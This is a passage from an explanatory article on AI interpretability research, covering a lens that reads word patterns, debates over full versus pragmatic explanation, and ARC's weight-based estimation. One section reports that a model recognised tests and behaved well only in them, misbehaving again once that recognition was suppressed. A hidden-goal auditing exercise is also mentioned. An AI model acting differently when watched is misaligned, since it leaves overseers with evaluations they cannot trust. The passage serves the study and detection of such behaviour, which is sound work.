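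The patterns readable with the lens account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. To test how much the rest matters, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of each unstated step into a readable part and a remainder. Swapping only the readable part produced the expected new answer on 61% of questions. Swapping the remainder produced it on 28%, but this fell to 6% when the team prevented the remainder from affecting the readable part. Most of the influence on these answers therefore passes through the small part that people can read.

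Other abilities bypass this part. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the readable pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. When the team suppressed most of the readable patterns, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and pick out answers from a passage, but its score on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero.

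About 25 of these word patterns are active at a time, and many are closely related, such as "whale" and "fish". Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cite a later analysis that found around six separate ideas. That is slightly more than the three to five items people can hold in working memory, so a person can take in the whole list. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache also compare the model's wrong account of how it adds with the stories people invent about their own behaviour. They suggest that both people and the model can report only part of what happens inside them.

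However, a list of words doesn't show how the model computes its answer. Someone who sees 21 followed by 42 learns what the model worked out and in which order, but not how it doubled the number. The lens also has no single entry for an idea that takes several words to name, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Neel Nanda, who led the work on the adding network and now leads a team at Google DeepMind, repeated the main experiments on the model Qwen 3.6 27B and got the same core results. He expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and thinks it will miss some important things and give many false positives.

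### The case for full explanations

Researchers disagree about what to aim for. Some still want to reverse-engineer whole models, which means explaining everything a model does in terms of its parts. Their best argument is that a partial explanation might leave out the part that matters. If researchers have explained 95% of a model that behaves dangerously in one rare situation, the cause may well be in the other 5%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed out that for decades most people thought it impossible to see inside neural networks, until Chris Olah and others began to do so systematically.

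Critics reply that the field has had years to show that full explanation is possible and has managed it only for toy models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has been disappointed by progress toward that goal, including its own. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features much as Anthropic's graphs do. The features always left part of the activity unexplained, and the team sees no sign that this error will disappear. Models, like brains, can also compensate when researchers disable one part, which makes the effects of damage hard to interpret. ARC instead concludes from the slow progress that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. It thinks they should be able to explain a few hundred weights easily before they attempt billions.

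### Partial explanations that are useful

Google DeepMind's interpretability team now judges an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites work at Anthropic as an example to follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team found a pattern of activity associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model, and the pattern that worked best came from comparing its activity on two prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent far more effort on, did no better.

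This is a strong argument, because researchers used partial knowledge to correct a false conclusion about a model that people were going to use. But Google DeepMind itself notes that subtracting a pattern can have side effects. Researchers therefore need to know more about the mechanism to show that the model behaved differently because it no longer recognised the test, and not for some other reason.

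*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that aiming for usefulness will crowd out understanding. If researchers have to beat simpler methods that never look inside a model, they will drop work that explains the model but doesn't score well. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Google DeepMind answers the objection partly by counting tests of understanding as practical tasks. In one such test, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who had not been told about it tried to find it. A team that wants only to explain something can also use its explanation to predict the result of a new experiment, as Gao's team did with the brackets.

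### Doubts that a short explanation exists

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the field started from a mistaken assumption. They note that the largest models take up terabytes, and argue that there may be no way to compress them into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They compare models to other complex systems, such as the weather, which meteorologists study without following each molecule. They recommend working from the top down, by finding patterns across many units that correspond to things like honesty and using them to monitor and control models. Lillicrap and Kording had a similar doubt about trained networks, but focused on the training recipe instead.

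A model's size alone is weak evidence about whether people can follow an explanation of it. The adding network has about 900 kilobytes of weights and an explanation that fits on a page, while ARC's network has less than two kilobytes and no full explanation. Lillicrap and Kording's argument about arbitrary facts is stronger, since a language model has to store many of them. But as with a dictionary, there could still be a short explanation of how the model looks up facts and combines them. The Dallas graph and the swaps of "spider" and "ant" are small parts of such an explanation.

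Recent results also give Hendrycks and Hiscott some support. The J-lens and the pattern that Lindsey's team subtracted are both spread over many units, and researchers found them by asking what the whole model was representing or doing, not by combining explanations of single units. If this kind of work continues to succeed, people may have short, useful accounts of what large models represent but still no account of how the weights produce those representations.

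### Explanations that no one has to read

ARC would give up the requirement that a person can follow the explanation. It treats an explanation of a network as a way to estimate how well the network performs by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. A computer could find and use such an explanation, however long it was. ARC calls this approach ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not" interpretability. This would be somewhat like the proof of the four-colour theorem, in which people understand why the method works and a computer checks the many cases.

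ARC's best argument concerns rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion uses, a company that tests it a million times has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong. An estimate based on the model's structure could in principle reveal the danger without anyone seeing an example. Partial explanations that people can read might easily miss it.

So far the method works only on tiny networks. ARC's estimate for the ten-weight network took far less computation than testing it on random lists, and its estimate for the 32-weight network took about the same amount. ARC says that just matching random testing with the same amount of computation would be a major breakthrough for most of its larger networks, including the one with 432 weights. Hilton presented this as a practical intermediate target because it is easier to reach than full understanding and anyone can check whether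 a method has reached it.

Even if the method worked on large models, it would face the harder problem of defining the behavior to be measured. The computer can estimate how often a model gives a wrong sum because people can define a wrong sum exactly. Nobody has an exact definition of deceiving a user or helping with a crime, so someone would have to find a substitute that a computer can check. To judge the substitute, they would need some idea of how the model might deceive people in ways it would miss.
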